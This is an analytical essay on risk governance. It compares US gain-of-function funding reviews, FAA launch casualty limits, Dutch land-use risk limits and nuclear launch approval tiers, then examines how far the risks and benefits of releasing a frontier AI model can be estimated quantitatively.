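Since 2017 the US government has required a risk-benefit review before it funds certain experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The hazardous research itself has to pass this review, whereas in the nuclear cases the safeguard had to pass. Only four projects had reached the full review by July 2025, and none went ahead as first proposed. Two broader funding halts, in 2014 and 2025, probably stopped more research than these reviews did, and officials imposed both halts before working out the rules.

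### Why funding stopped in 2014

Gain of function means a genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes happen in nature, and scientists also make them in laboratories, mostly without unusual danger. The dispute is about a small group of experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily among people or cause worse illness. Researchers do this work to learn which natural changes might lead to a pandemic.

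The dispute became public in 2011, over two studies funded by NIH. Scientists had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 seldom spreads from person to person, but it had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape or someone could misuse the published results. In January 2012, 39 researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they didn't end the pause until a year later.

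In October 2014, after several unrelated safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House went further and stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. NIH identified 18 projects and later exempted seven. The full effect is hard to trace. In *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the Congressional Research Service could not establish which of an initial 36 projects had stopped.

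### Two estimates, 40 million times apart

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause. They wanted a quantitative risk assessment before the research resumed, and gave a rough example. US laboratories registered to hold the most dangerous pathogens had reported four infections among high-containment workers over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about one per 500 laboratory-years. Simple models gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that such an infection would spread worldwide. Multiplying the two gave a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

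To estimate the number of deaths, they multiplied the share of people infected in past flu pandemics (24 to 38 percent) by a world population of 7 billion and a death rate of 1 to 60 percent. They reported 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, and 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The 2 million looks like an arithmetic slip, because their lowest inputs give about 17 million deaths, which also fits the expected figure of roughly 2,000.

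In January 2015 the virologist Ron Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, calculated that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. Fouchier had led one of the two ferret studies, at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. He used the same US records but noted that none of the infections involved a virus, so he put the infection rate below one per 70,000 person-years. He assumed that sealed cabinets, training and other precautions made his laboratory ten times safer than that rate implied. He then lowered the risk further by assuming that vaccination was 65 percent effective and antiviral drugs 80 percent.

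Fouchier also assumed that an infected worker would be much less likely to start an outbreak. Vaccination and drugs would cut the amount of virus the worker gave off by a factor of 100, quarantine would cut the worker's contacts by another factor of 100, and the virus would be half as transmissible as a pandemic strain.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infected workers per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1 million |
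| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Combined risk per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 33 billion |
| Deaths if it spreads | 2 million to 1.4 billion | No figure, but far fewer |

The infection rates differ by a factor of 2,000 and the chances of spread by a factor of 20,000, so the combined risks differ by a factor of about 40 million.

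Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected that the true rate of viral infection could be above zero even though none had been recorded. If something has not happened in *n* years of observation, its yearly rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15 percent, not much below the 0.2 percent they had used. They also pointed to viral infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan. Fouchier's person-years included everyone with access to the pathogens, however little time they spent inside. Using hours worked at NIH's infectious disease institute, Lipsitch and Inglesby put the infection rate at about 1 percent per full-time year.

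Fouchier also multiplied the effects of the safeguards as if they failed independently. If workers didn't notice one infection in 20, they would get neither the drugs, which he expected to cut the risk fivefold, nor the quarantine, which he expected to cut it a hundredfold, in those cases. His final risk would then be about 26 times higher. That is still only about one event in 1.3 billion years, so several of his assumptions would have to be badly wrong before the danger became serious. The tenfold safety gain could be one of them, since Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured it.

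The higher estimate has weaknesses too, and Lipsitch and Inglesby listed several. Laboratories doing this work usually have stronger precautions than the average high-containment laboratory, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. Fouchier added that the 60 percent death rate for H5N1 leaves out mild cases that nobody tested.

Lynn Klotz (2015), of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, combined the two approaches. He assumed that all 30 laboratories doing such research were as careful as Fouchier's, but kept a 10 percent chance that an infection in the community would become a pandemic. This gave a pandemic risk of 3 in 100,000. If a pandemic killed 140 million people, as he thought possible, the expected death toll would be 4,200.

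Fouchier (2015) answered that many of these objections apply equally to natural pathogens and do not justify restricting one line of research. He is right about natural strains that can already cause a pandemic, but his argument is weaker for H5N1, which does not spread easily among people unless it changes.

### What Gryphon could measure

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to analyse the risks and benefits during the pause. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes an eight-month study in three parts. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents, partly quantified the risk of theft or misuse, and assessed the benefits separately. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory committee, wrote the guidelines for the study. NIH oversaw the contractor (NSABB, 2016), although it had funded the research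 in dispute and Lipsitch and Inglesby had wanted people without a stake in the outcome to direct the work.

NIH had asked Gryphon for the absolute risk of an accident. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain that missing data forced them to give a relative measure instead, comparing work on modified strains with work on natural ones. Suppose a modified strain is five times as risky as the natural one. The increase hardly matters if the natural strain has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a pandemic each year, but it is alarming if that chance is one in 10,000. They acknowledge that without absolute numbers, the debate over how much risk was acceptable remained unresolved.

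The missing data were mainly about human error, which Gryphon found to be the largest source of accident risk. In one type of accident, a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. But Gryphon found only one set of error measurements from biological workplaces, a study of bites suffered by veterinary technicians in Minnesota, so it had to take most of its error rates from aerospace and nuclear power.

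Ritterson and Casagrande contrasted this with aviation. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, weeks after another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. US regulators then set up a no-fault system for reporting such incidents. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a similar system for laboratories, along with about $5 million a year for safety research. NSABB recommended a database of incidents, but the White House left it out of its 2017 guidance. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported that there was still no single collection of laboratory incidents.

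Gryphon's report also contained some evidence on absolute risk. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes from it a 0.002 to 0.1 percent yearly chance that an accident in US research of this kind would cause a pandemic. That range is wide, but far narrower than the gap between Fouchier's estimates and those of his critics. Some experts quoted by the science magazine Undark think existing data cannot support reliable figures.

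Deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate. *Gain-of-Function Research*, the ethical analysis that NIH commissioned alongside Gryphon's study, says this is partly because malicious people are unpredictable. The same difficulty affects expert estimates of AI misuse.

The advisory board and the public had little time to absorb all this before the board met in January 2016. Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* that critics had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, and he limited himself to the chapter on accidents.

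### Benefits without a number

Gryphon assessed the benefits in words rather than numbers. Analysts can count laboratory infections, at least in principle. But a finding about a virus may help someone design a vaccine ten years later, together with hundreds of other findings, and it is hard to say how many of the lives saved are due to one experiment.

Experts still disagree about whether such research has produced any practical benefit. GAO auditors interviewed eight specialists for *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one called the advances incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses, such as the one that causes COVID-19. Part of the disagreement is that supporters count findings that contribute to a vaccine later, while some critics count only research that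 developers used directly.

Virologists who support the experiments say they help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and decide which vaccines to stockpile. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted this, because a mutation that is dangerous in one strain may do nothing in another. They also argued that a review should count only the benefits beyond what the same money could achieve through safer flu research, better surveillance or vaccine development. Unexpected discoveries don't change this, since the safer research might produce them too. Their argument is strong, but it also requires estimating what the alternatives would achieve. NSABB thought some of the knowledge could not be obtained any other way.

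A break-even calculation shows how much depends on the missing number. Gryphon estimated that an outbreak of a natural flu virus from a laboratory could kill 4 million to 80 million people. If a modified virus did similar harm, Gryphon's range of probabilities would imply 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year. Natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. If each kills 10 million people, the average is about 333,000 deaths a year. To break even, the research would have to cut that toll by 0.02 percent at the low end of the risk range and by 24 percent at the high end. A reduction of 0.02 percent is easy to believe, unlike one of 24 percent, but nobody has the evidence to say where between them the true figures lie.

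### Four projects in eight years

The advisory board recommended resuming funding once the government had a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, introduced one in December 2017 and lifted the pause, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. HHS reviewers applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits to society justified the risks and whether the researchers could handle an accident. The criteria resembled a substantive test, but reviewers had no numerical threshold or fixed method for deciding whether a project passed.

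Before a proposal could reach the department's review, scientists reviewing it for NIH looked for biological hazards and judged whether the safeguards were adequate. A committee at NIH's infectious disease institute then decided whether the proposal needed the department's review. If it did, the researchers could go through the review, remove the part that required it, or submit a different proposal.

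GAO reports that NIH had referred only four projects for review by July 2025. Researchers changed three of them or removed elements to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. For two of the four, the reviewers found no safer way to answer the same scientific question and recommended changes meant to increase the benefits while reducing the risks. This is better evidence of influence than most agencies can offer, because every project the reviewers received was either changed or not funded. But the fourth project's lack of funding does not by itself prove that the reviewers rejected it.

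The small total could mean that such research is rare, that scientists avoided it, or that NIH referred too little. The bat coronavirus research that the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance ran with the Wuhan Institute of Virology illustrates the last possibility, and shows how the decision about what to review can matter more than the review itself. NIH reportedly concluded that one of the studies fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework. Critics thought it belonged under both. Those who agreed with NIH replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the scientists had not made it more transmissible.

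Outsiders had little chance to check such decisions. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (2020), Inglesby and Lipsitch called for HHS to publish its reviews before the research began and for senior officials to approve each project. GAO asked HHS in 2023 to disclose more about who the reviewers were and how they applied the criteria, but HHS had not done so by December 2025. HHS agencies were sending details of risk reviews to the White House without publishing them. Some officials told GAO they would support releasing general information, such as the number of projects turned down because of risk.

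### Analysis, pause or politics

The order of events suggests that risk-benefit analysis did little to stop the research. The 2014 pause began before Gryphon started its analysis, which later helped end the pause by giving the advisory board grounds to recommend case-by-case review. The main effect of the analysis was therefore to let most of the research resume under closer supervision. However, the pause lasted more than three years, partly because the government was waiting for the analysis and the new rules.

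The Biden administration's 2024 policy would have extended the reviews to more pathogens and combined the 2017 framework with separate rules on research that others could misuse. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH suspended projects that June, and the replacement took more than fourteen months.

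By then, the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the politics. More people, including the President, found a laboratory accident easy to imagine, though no new estimate had resolved the dispute between Fouchier and his critics. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory or research accident, while the Democratic minority considered both that and a natural origin plausible. The literature that GAO reviewed identified no outbreak that had definitely resulted from gain-of-function research, though one of GAO's eight experts was convinced that COVID-19 had.

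### The 2026 prohibition

On 20 July 2026 the White House issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which ends federal funding for a class of experiments instead of weighing each one. The class covers research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if the result could seriously damage society. The government justifies the ban by saying that in clear cases the benefits do not outweigh the risks, but it gives no figures for either.

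Risk-benefit analysis still applies to borderline research. Scientists whose work might produce one of the seven outcomes must submit a full assessment to a single independent review body, which has about 90 days to make a recommendation. The body mainly makes sure that the project stays out of the prohibited class. The scientists' safety plan must likewise show how they will avoid prohibited research, not how they would do it safely. A 30-day review is available for emergencies and national security if the benefits exceed the risks.

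The prohibition leaves officials some discretion. A footnote to the definition states that when research contributes to vaccines or treatments, they should weigh that benefit against the possible harm. A scientist might therefore argue that a promising vaccine study falls outside the prohibited class. Whether the prohibition applies would then depend on benefits that haven't been measured.

The policy does address two weaknesses of the 2017 system. The review body must publish its recommendations every year, and it may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers declare that the rules don't apply. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their detailed instructions, due by January 2027, and set up the reviews.

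According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of tighter restrictions worry that a broad definition will cover harmless research and that scientists will move their work to countries with weaker rules. Scientists could also move it to private companies. Gryphon estimated in 2023 that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report prohibited experiments they fund from other sources, but the policy only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar checks. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law.

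## Does a fixed risk limit bind more than a weighing of costs and benefits?

In US commercial space launch, a fixed risk limit influences where and when rockets fly, and it has led to at least one refusal. It is stricter than a cost-benefit test in one respect, because a company can't offset excess risk by promising larger benefits. But officials can grant exceptions or raise the limit, and operators can sometimes meet it by refining the risk estimate instead of changing the rocket.

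### Calculating expected casualties

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches. The current federal rules, in the eCFR's *Safety criteria*, limit the public's risk from a launch to 0.0001 expected casualties (deaths or serious injuries), or one for every 10,000 launches. The risk to any one person may not exceed one in a million per launch.

To estimate the total, analysts list the ways a flight could fail. For each one, they multiply its probability (P) by the area in which debris would injure anyone present (A) and by the number of people per unit of area (D). They then add up the results:

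Expected casualties = Σ (P × A × D)

The FAA's *Expected Casualty Calculations for Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Missions* (2000) works through an imaginary mission. The rocket has a 5 percent chance of failing in its first five minutes, while it is over land. Its debris would endanger 16,133 square feet, and the analyst assumes 600 people live on every square mile below. The result is about 0.017 expected casualties, almost 600 times the 0.00003 limit at the time.

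The analyst then refines the estimate to account for the rocket passing over the city only in the last two of those 300 seconds, when it has burned enough fuel to reduce the danger area to 3,892 square feet. The estimate falls to 0.000028 and the mission passes, although neither the rocket nor its route has changed.

This is a legitimate way to save work, since an applicant who meets the limit under pessimistic assumptions needs no further analysis. But the refined figure assumes that failure is equally likely in every second. If the rocket dropped its first stage during those two seconds, making failure ten times as likely, the estimate would be about 0.00028, which exceeds even today's limit.

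### What operators change

Operators can lower the estimate by flying around towns, moving the launch site, adding backup systems or clearing people from the danger area. Many rockets also carry a system that ends the flight if they go off course. For an unproven rocket, the FAA guidance suggests assuming it is certain to fail and choosing a route with few enough people below to still meet the limit. In its example, that meant flying the launch phase over land with fewer than one person per 19 square miles.

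The best-documented refusal came in December 2020, when the FAA denied SpaceX's request for a waiver to exceed the public risk limit with SN8, a prototype of its Starship rocket. SpaceX launched anyway, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA approves Starship test after saying SpaceX violated safety rules*, and the rocket exploded on landing without hurting anyone. The FAA then suspended testing at the site until SpaceX had investigated and made corrections. It approved the next flight about eight weeks after the violation.

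SpaceNews reported that the waiver request concerned the shock wave from an explosion, which can break windows far away. According to Futurism, SpaceX had complained that the data behind the estimate were "overly conservative". A cost-benefit test would have let SpaceX argue that the flight was worth the danger, but under the fixed limit it could only dispute the estimate or ask for an exception. SpaceX launched despite the refusal, so the limit depended on the FAA's willingness to punish the company afterwards.

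Starship's 2025 flights showed that a launch can endanger aircraft and still be judged within the risk limits. Three of the five flights ended in explosions, and two of those dropped debris across busy Caribbean air routes, ProPublica reported. At least 11 planes were in the zone that the FAA closed after the January explosion. They left within 15 minutes, but the zone stayed closed for more than an hour afterwards. Another plane, with 283 people aboard, didn't have enough fuel to wait and crossed the zone to land. Kelvin Coleman, who headed the FAA's space office at the time, said the risk had been "within the acceptable limits".

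The FAA nevertheless became more cautious. Before the May flight, it closed airspace along 1,600 nautical miles of the route and required SpaceX to launch outside peak hours. It cited an updated safety analysis, and Coleman said the earlier failures and Caribbean governments' concerns had also influenced the decision. The FAA therefore acted partly on experience and diplomatic pressure, after flights that had already met the numerical limits.

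### Moving the number and the method

The FAA has loosened the limit. Until 2016 it applied separate limits of 0.00003 to debris, toxic gas and blast, which allowed a total of 0.00009. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit of 0.0001. Because the FAA rounds estimates to one significant figure, a launch with an estimate of 0.000149 now passes.

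ACTA, a risk consultancy, objected that this was in effect 50 percent looser than Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that no estimate was precise enough for the difference to be meaningful. The Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, yet valid methods put its chance of failing on the next flight anywhere from below 2 percent to above 4 percent. Such imprecision is a good reason to round, but not a reason to round up rather than down. ACTA had suggested a limit of 0.00009, which would have kept estimates below 0.000095 under the same rounding. The FAA rejected both that and a request from the rocket company Blue Origin for a limit of 0.001.

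The changes proposed in 2026 keep the main limit but change how operators show they meet it. They follow President Trump's August 2025 order to streamline launch licensing. In October the FAA proposed that blast analyses consider only places where people actually are, not hypothetical locations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026). The FAA made three more proposals in November. One would let operators replace a casualty calculation for uncontrolled returns from orbit with evidence that the vehicle will break into small enough pieces, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026).

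Another November proposal concerns a separate limit of 0.01 on the casualties expected if a rocket goes off course. Some applicants had calculated one figure for flights that the safety system ends and another for flights that stray too far. The FAA wants a single average, weighted by probability, and describes the change as a clarification. Suppose the system works 95 percent of the time, with 0.002 expected casualties, and fails 5 percent of the time, with 0.1. The rocket would exceed the limit tenfold if the second figure were calculated separately, but it would pass with the weighted average, which is 0.0069.

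The numerical limit has so far survived better than environmental review. In July 2026 the FAA announced a proposal that would let it waive some environmental requirements for launch licences (*LIFTOFF*, 2026). Walsh's *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* reports that requirements protecting public safety would stay.

A limit per launch also allows total risk to grow with the number of launches. The FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025. If each had carried the maximum risk allowed, the public could expect one casualty about every 49 years at that rate. The transport department expects 10,000 launches and reentries a year by 2035, which would mean one casualty a year at the same risk per operation. Most flights are probably well below the limit, though, and another forecast, from the FAA, is for only 507 operations in 2036.

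### Nuclear material in space

For spacecraft carrying nuclear material, numerical thresholds mainly determine who must approve the launch. Some probes run on heat from decaying plutonium, and a launch accident could expose people to it. *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*, a 2019 presidential memorandum, directs planners to keep the probability of an accident below levels that depend on the highest radiation dose any member of the public would receive.

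| Highest dose to a member of the public | Safety guideline | Level that triggers closer review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 to 5 rem | No more than 1 in 100 | None |
| 5 to 25 rem | No more than 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million (Tier II) |
| Above 25 rem | No more than 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million (Tier III) |

The head of the sponsoring agency can approve a government mission in Tier I. Tier II also requires a board from several agencies to review the safety analysis, although the board does not do its own analysis. Tier III missions need the President's authorisation, which the White House science director can usually give. The amount of radioactive material or the type of reactor fuel can also put a mission in a higher tier. The transport secretary licenses commercial launches in every tier.

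Before 2019 the President's office effectively had to approve every nuclear launch, according to the American Institute of Physics. The tiers reserve that approval for the most dangerous missions. They are also less rigid than the FAA's limit, because the memorandum says only that planners should "seek to ensure" that they meet the guidelines. A mission with a 1 in 500,000 chance of a dose above 25 rem meets the guideline but still needs White House approval. An estimate just below one in a million would avoid that step, so the sponsor has a reason to prefer one.

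### The Dutch limit on land use

The Netherlands uses a risk limit to keep homes away from chemical plants and fuel depots. After a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede in 2000, killing 23 people, the government made the limit binding through a decree in 2004. Councils may not allow new homes, schools or hospitals where the risk of death from an accident at a plant or depot exceeds one in a million a year.

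Suppose a tank has a one in 100,000 chance of rupturing each year, and a rupture would kill half of the people standing 100 metres away and 5 percent of those 300 metres away. The yearly risk of death is then five in a million at the nearer spot and half in a million at the farther one. The legal limit lies between the two, so a council can allow houses only at the farther spot. The owner also can't expand the plant if that would push the risk at existing homes above the limit. In 2005 sellers of liquefied petroleum gas agreed to put heat-resistant coatings on their tankers and use better hoses, which reduced the distance they had to keep from homes.

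Dutch analysts calculate the risk to a hypothetical person who stands outdoors at a given location all year, so the limit can apply to an empty field before anyone builds on it. American launch regulators have less need for this assumption, because a launch lasts minutes and analysts can count the people nearby.

A limit on individual risk doesn't take into account how many people an accident would kill, and neither do the US nuclear health goals. The Dutch use a separate guide value for this, which becomes 100 times stricter for every tenfold increase in deaths. A council may exceed the guide value if it explains why, so officials weigh the danger to a whole neighbourhood against other considerations, but they may not exceed the limit on the risk to each resident.

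### A limit is no better than the estimate

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, described NASA's risk estimates in an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24.

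NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, so the engineers were much closer. The managers had relied partly on past success. They treated hot-gas damage to the booster seals as acceptable because the flights on which it occurred had returned safely.

Some of the reasoning Feynman criticised came from a 1985 NASA safety analysis for missions carrying plutonium. If one Shuttle accident in 50 exposed someone to more than 25 rem, the managers' estimate of accident risk would put the chance of such an exposure at 1 in 5 million per flight, which would not require the President's approval under the 2019 tiers. The engineers' estimate would put it at 1 in 5,000, which would require approval and is 20 times the guideline.

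A good safety record can't settle such a dispute when the limit is very low. The Air Force carried out more than 5,000 launches under its old limit. Even if none caused a public casualty, by the 3/*n* rule used for laboratory infections, the rate of casualty-causing accidents could still be as high as about 6 in every 10,000 launches. That is six times the rate the present limit would allow if each accident injured one person. Analysts therefore have to calculate the risk to people on the ground, although they can check how often rockets fail.

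Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identify a more general problem. A calculated probability is correct only if the analysis behind it is sound, and the theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong. The full probability of an accident is therefore:

P(accident) = P(accident if sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose analysts estimate a 1 in 10 million chance that a mission will cause a severe radiation dose, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that their analysis is flawed and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flawed analysis alone contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the estimate. The mission appears to be below the one-in-a-million threshold for presidential approval, but its risk is actually ten times that threshold.

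The problem is worst for the smallest estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a dangerous black hole. Nobody can be that certain that a safety argument is sound. A flawed argument can still have a correct conclusion, so this doesn't make the collider dangerous, but confidence in its safety should depend on how well physicists have checked the argument. The same applies to Fouchier's estimate of less than one laboratory outbreak in 33 billion years.

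### Limits and weighing compared

A risk limit gives analysts fewer figures to adjust. It requires no discount rate, value of a statistical life or forecast of benefits, so the methods that made the Shuttle look profitable would not help a launch meet it. But an exact threshold gives sponsors a number to aim for, as the minimum benefit-cost ratios of some British funders did. The Dutch government reduces analysts' remaining freedom by requiring them to use the same software and standard accident rates. This prevents a company from searching for a more favourable model, but an error in the official one affects every site.

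A limit that ignores benefits is harder to argue around, but complying with it can be expensive. At $13 million per life, 0.0001 expected casualties are valued at about $1,300, even if every casualty is a death. Almost any commercial launch is worth more than that, so a cost-benefit test would permit risks far above the limit. Before 2016, a company that estimated 0.000149 expected casualties instead of 0.00009 had to spend at least $137,000, according to the FAA, preparing a waiver request, though the extra expected harm was worth less than $1,000.

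There is still a good argument for a strict limit, because people under a rocket's path haven't agreed to the danger and may gain nothing from the launch, whereas a cost-benefit test would let the company's profits outweigh their injuries. Officials also consider benefits when they set the limit. In 2016 the FAA said it would review the limit in light of the industry's safety record and the "benefits provided".

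A fixed risk limit and a cost-benefit test are both hard to apply when nobody can estimate the probability of an accident. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger decision with decisions about AI, argues that officials often have to rely on rough expert judgement because doing nothing is also a choice. A limit can still place the burden of uncertainty on the operator by requiring a pessimistic estimate. A cost-benefit test can do the same if the hazardous activity has to pass it, but the activity's sponsor can offset a pessimistic estimate of harm with an optimistic estimate of benefits.

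Some launch rules limit the harm a failure could cause, however unlikely the failure is. For example, operators can meet the requirement to prevent mass casualties by showing that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties. Insisting that the rocket will almost never fail does not help a manager pass this test. Rocket companies can meet it by flying over empty ocean, but a laboratory working on a virus that could cause a pandemic has no equivalent way to limit the harm, so the same rule would amount to a ban on its work.

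## Can the risks and benefits of a frontier AI release be estimated?

Researchers can roughly estimate the harm from everyday cybercrime that releasing a frontier AI model would cause, though plausible estimates still differ by a factor of ten or more. They have no reliable figures for rare catastrophes, which could account for most of the expected loss. Benefits are easier to observe once people use a model, but releasing it now may add only the benefits that would be lost during a short delay. Once a calculation includes a small chance of an immense loss, the result depends mainly on how the analyst treats that chance.

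### From test scores to expected harm

AI companies usually assess a model's danger by testing what it can do, such as finding flaws in software or explaining a laboratory procedure. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that a test score is only one input to a risk estimate. It doesn't show how many criminals would use the model, how often they would succeed or how much damage they would do.

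*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a six-step method for filling this gap. Analysts choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, victim and attack method. They break each scenario into quantities they can estimate: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step of the attack, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate these quantities for a world without AI, mainly from records of past attacks.

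The analysts choose a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, and rank the tasks by difficulty. Experts estimate what each quantity would be if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, then revises these after a group discussion. A computer simulation then combines the answers.

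Suppose the scenario is ransomware, in which criminals break into small companies' networks, lock their files and demand payment. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 75 |
| Chance that every step succeeds | 5% | 9% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 |
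| Expected damage per year | $50m | $202.5m |

The 5 percent is the product of three probabilities: 20 percent for breaking in, 50 percent for spreading through the network and 50 percent for locking the files. AI raises the first two to 30 and 60 percent. Expected damage quadruples even though none of the four inputs doubles. The increase, about $150 million a year, is the risk that AI adds.

The simulation replaces these single figures with ranges. On each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplies these values. Many runs produce a distribution of yearly losses, which shows, for example, the chance that losses exceed $1 billion. The average can be far above the typical result. If 900 of 1,000 runs gave $100 million and the other 100 gave $3 billion, the average would be $390 million.

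### Published estimates and their spread

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. In seven of the nine, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected losses. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

One reason is that AI supplied most of the estimates. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which required about 50 estimates from each. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of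 attackers were up to 70 percent lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the increase in risk based on the human experts' figures could be more than ten times as large as the increase based on the simulated ones.

In the two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce losses, part of the reduction was an artefact of the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the most expensive outcomes. The average from the human estimates, by contrast, lay above the middle half of the simulated results, which means a few extreme draws had a large effect on the expected loss.

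*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula. AI companies set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and word them so differently that outsiders can hardly compare them. The researchers tried to translate the thresholds into expected harm. They calculated that public access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime losses.

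The researchers started from a published estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year without AI, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Because the added loss is proportional to this estimate, it could be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion even if every other input were right. Most of the other inputs were the researchers' own assumptions. They also left out defenders' use of AI. If that use prevented half of the extra phishing and other simple crime, the added loss would fall to $43.1 billion.

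All these figures are well above $1 billion, the amount of damage that Anterola and colleagues took from California's AI safety law as a benchmark. The comparison is limited because the law refers to a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes. A model could add tens of billions of dollars in fraud without causing a catastrophe as the law defines it.

Surveys can cover more risks, but in less detail. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 above 10 percent for 18 of the risks if governments and companies carried on as usual, and for five with practical precautions. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At $13 million a life, a million deaths would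 be valued at $13 trillion, 130 times the financial threshold, so a cost-benefit analysis would need a separate probability for each outcome.

### Why the largest losses are hardest to estimate

Analysts of ransomware can study thousands of real attacks, but there is no similar record for engineered pandemics. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical estimate. They divided an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to evading detection. Existing tests of AI models mostly cover planning and some laboratory work. Researchers have no agreed tests that cover turning a pathogen into a weapon and spreading it.

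Analysts can therefore estimate only the relative change in risk, as Gryphon did for laboratory accidents. If AI advice raises the chance of planning an attack properly from 20 to 80 percent, it quadruples the chance that the attack succeeds, but the chance of success without the advice depends on stages that nobody has tested.

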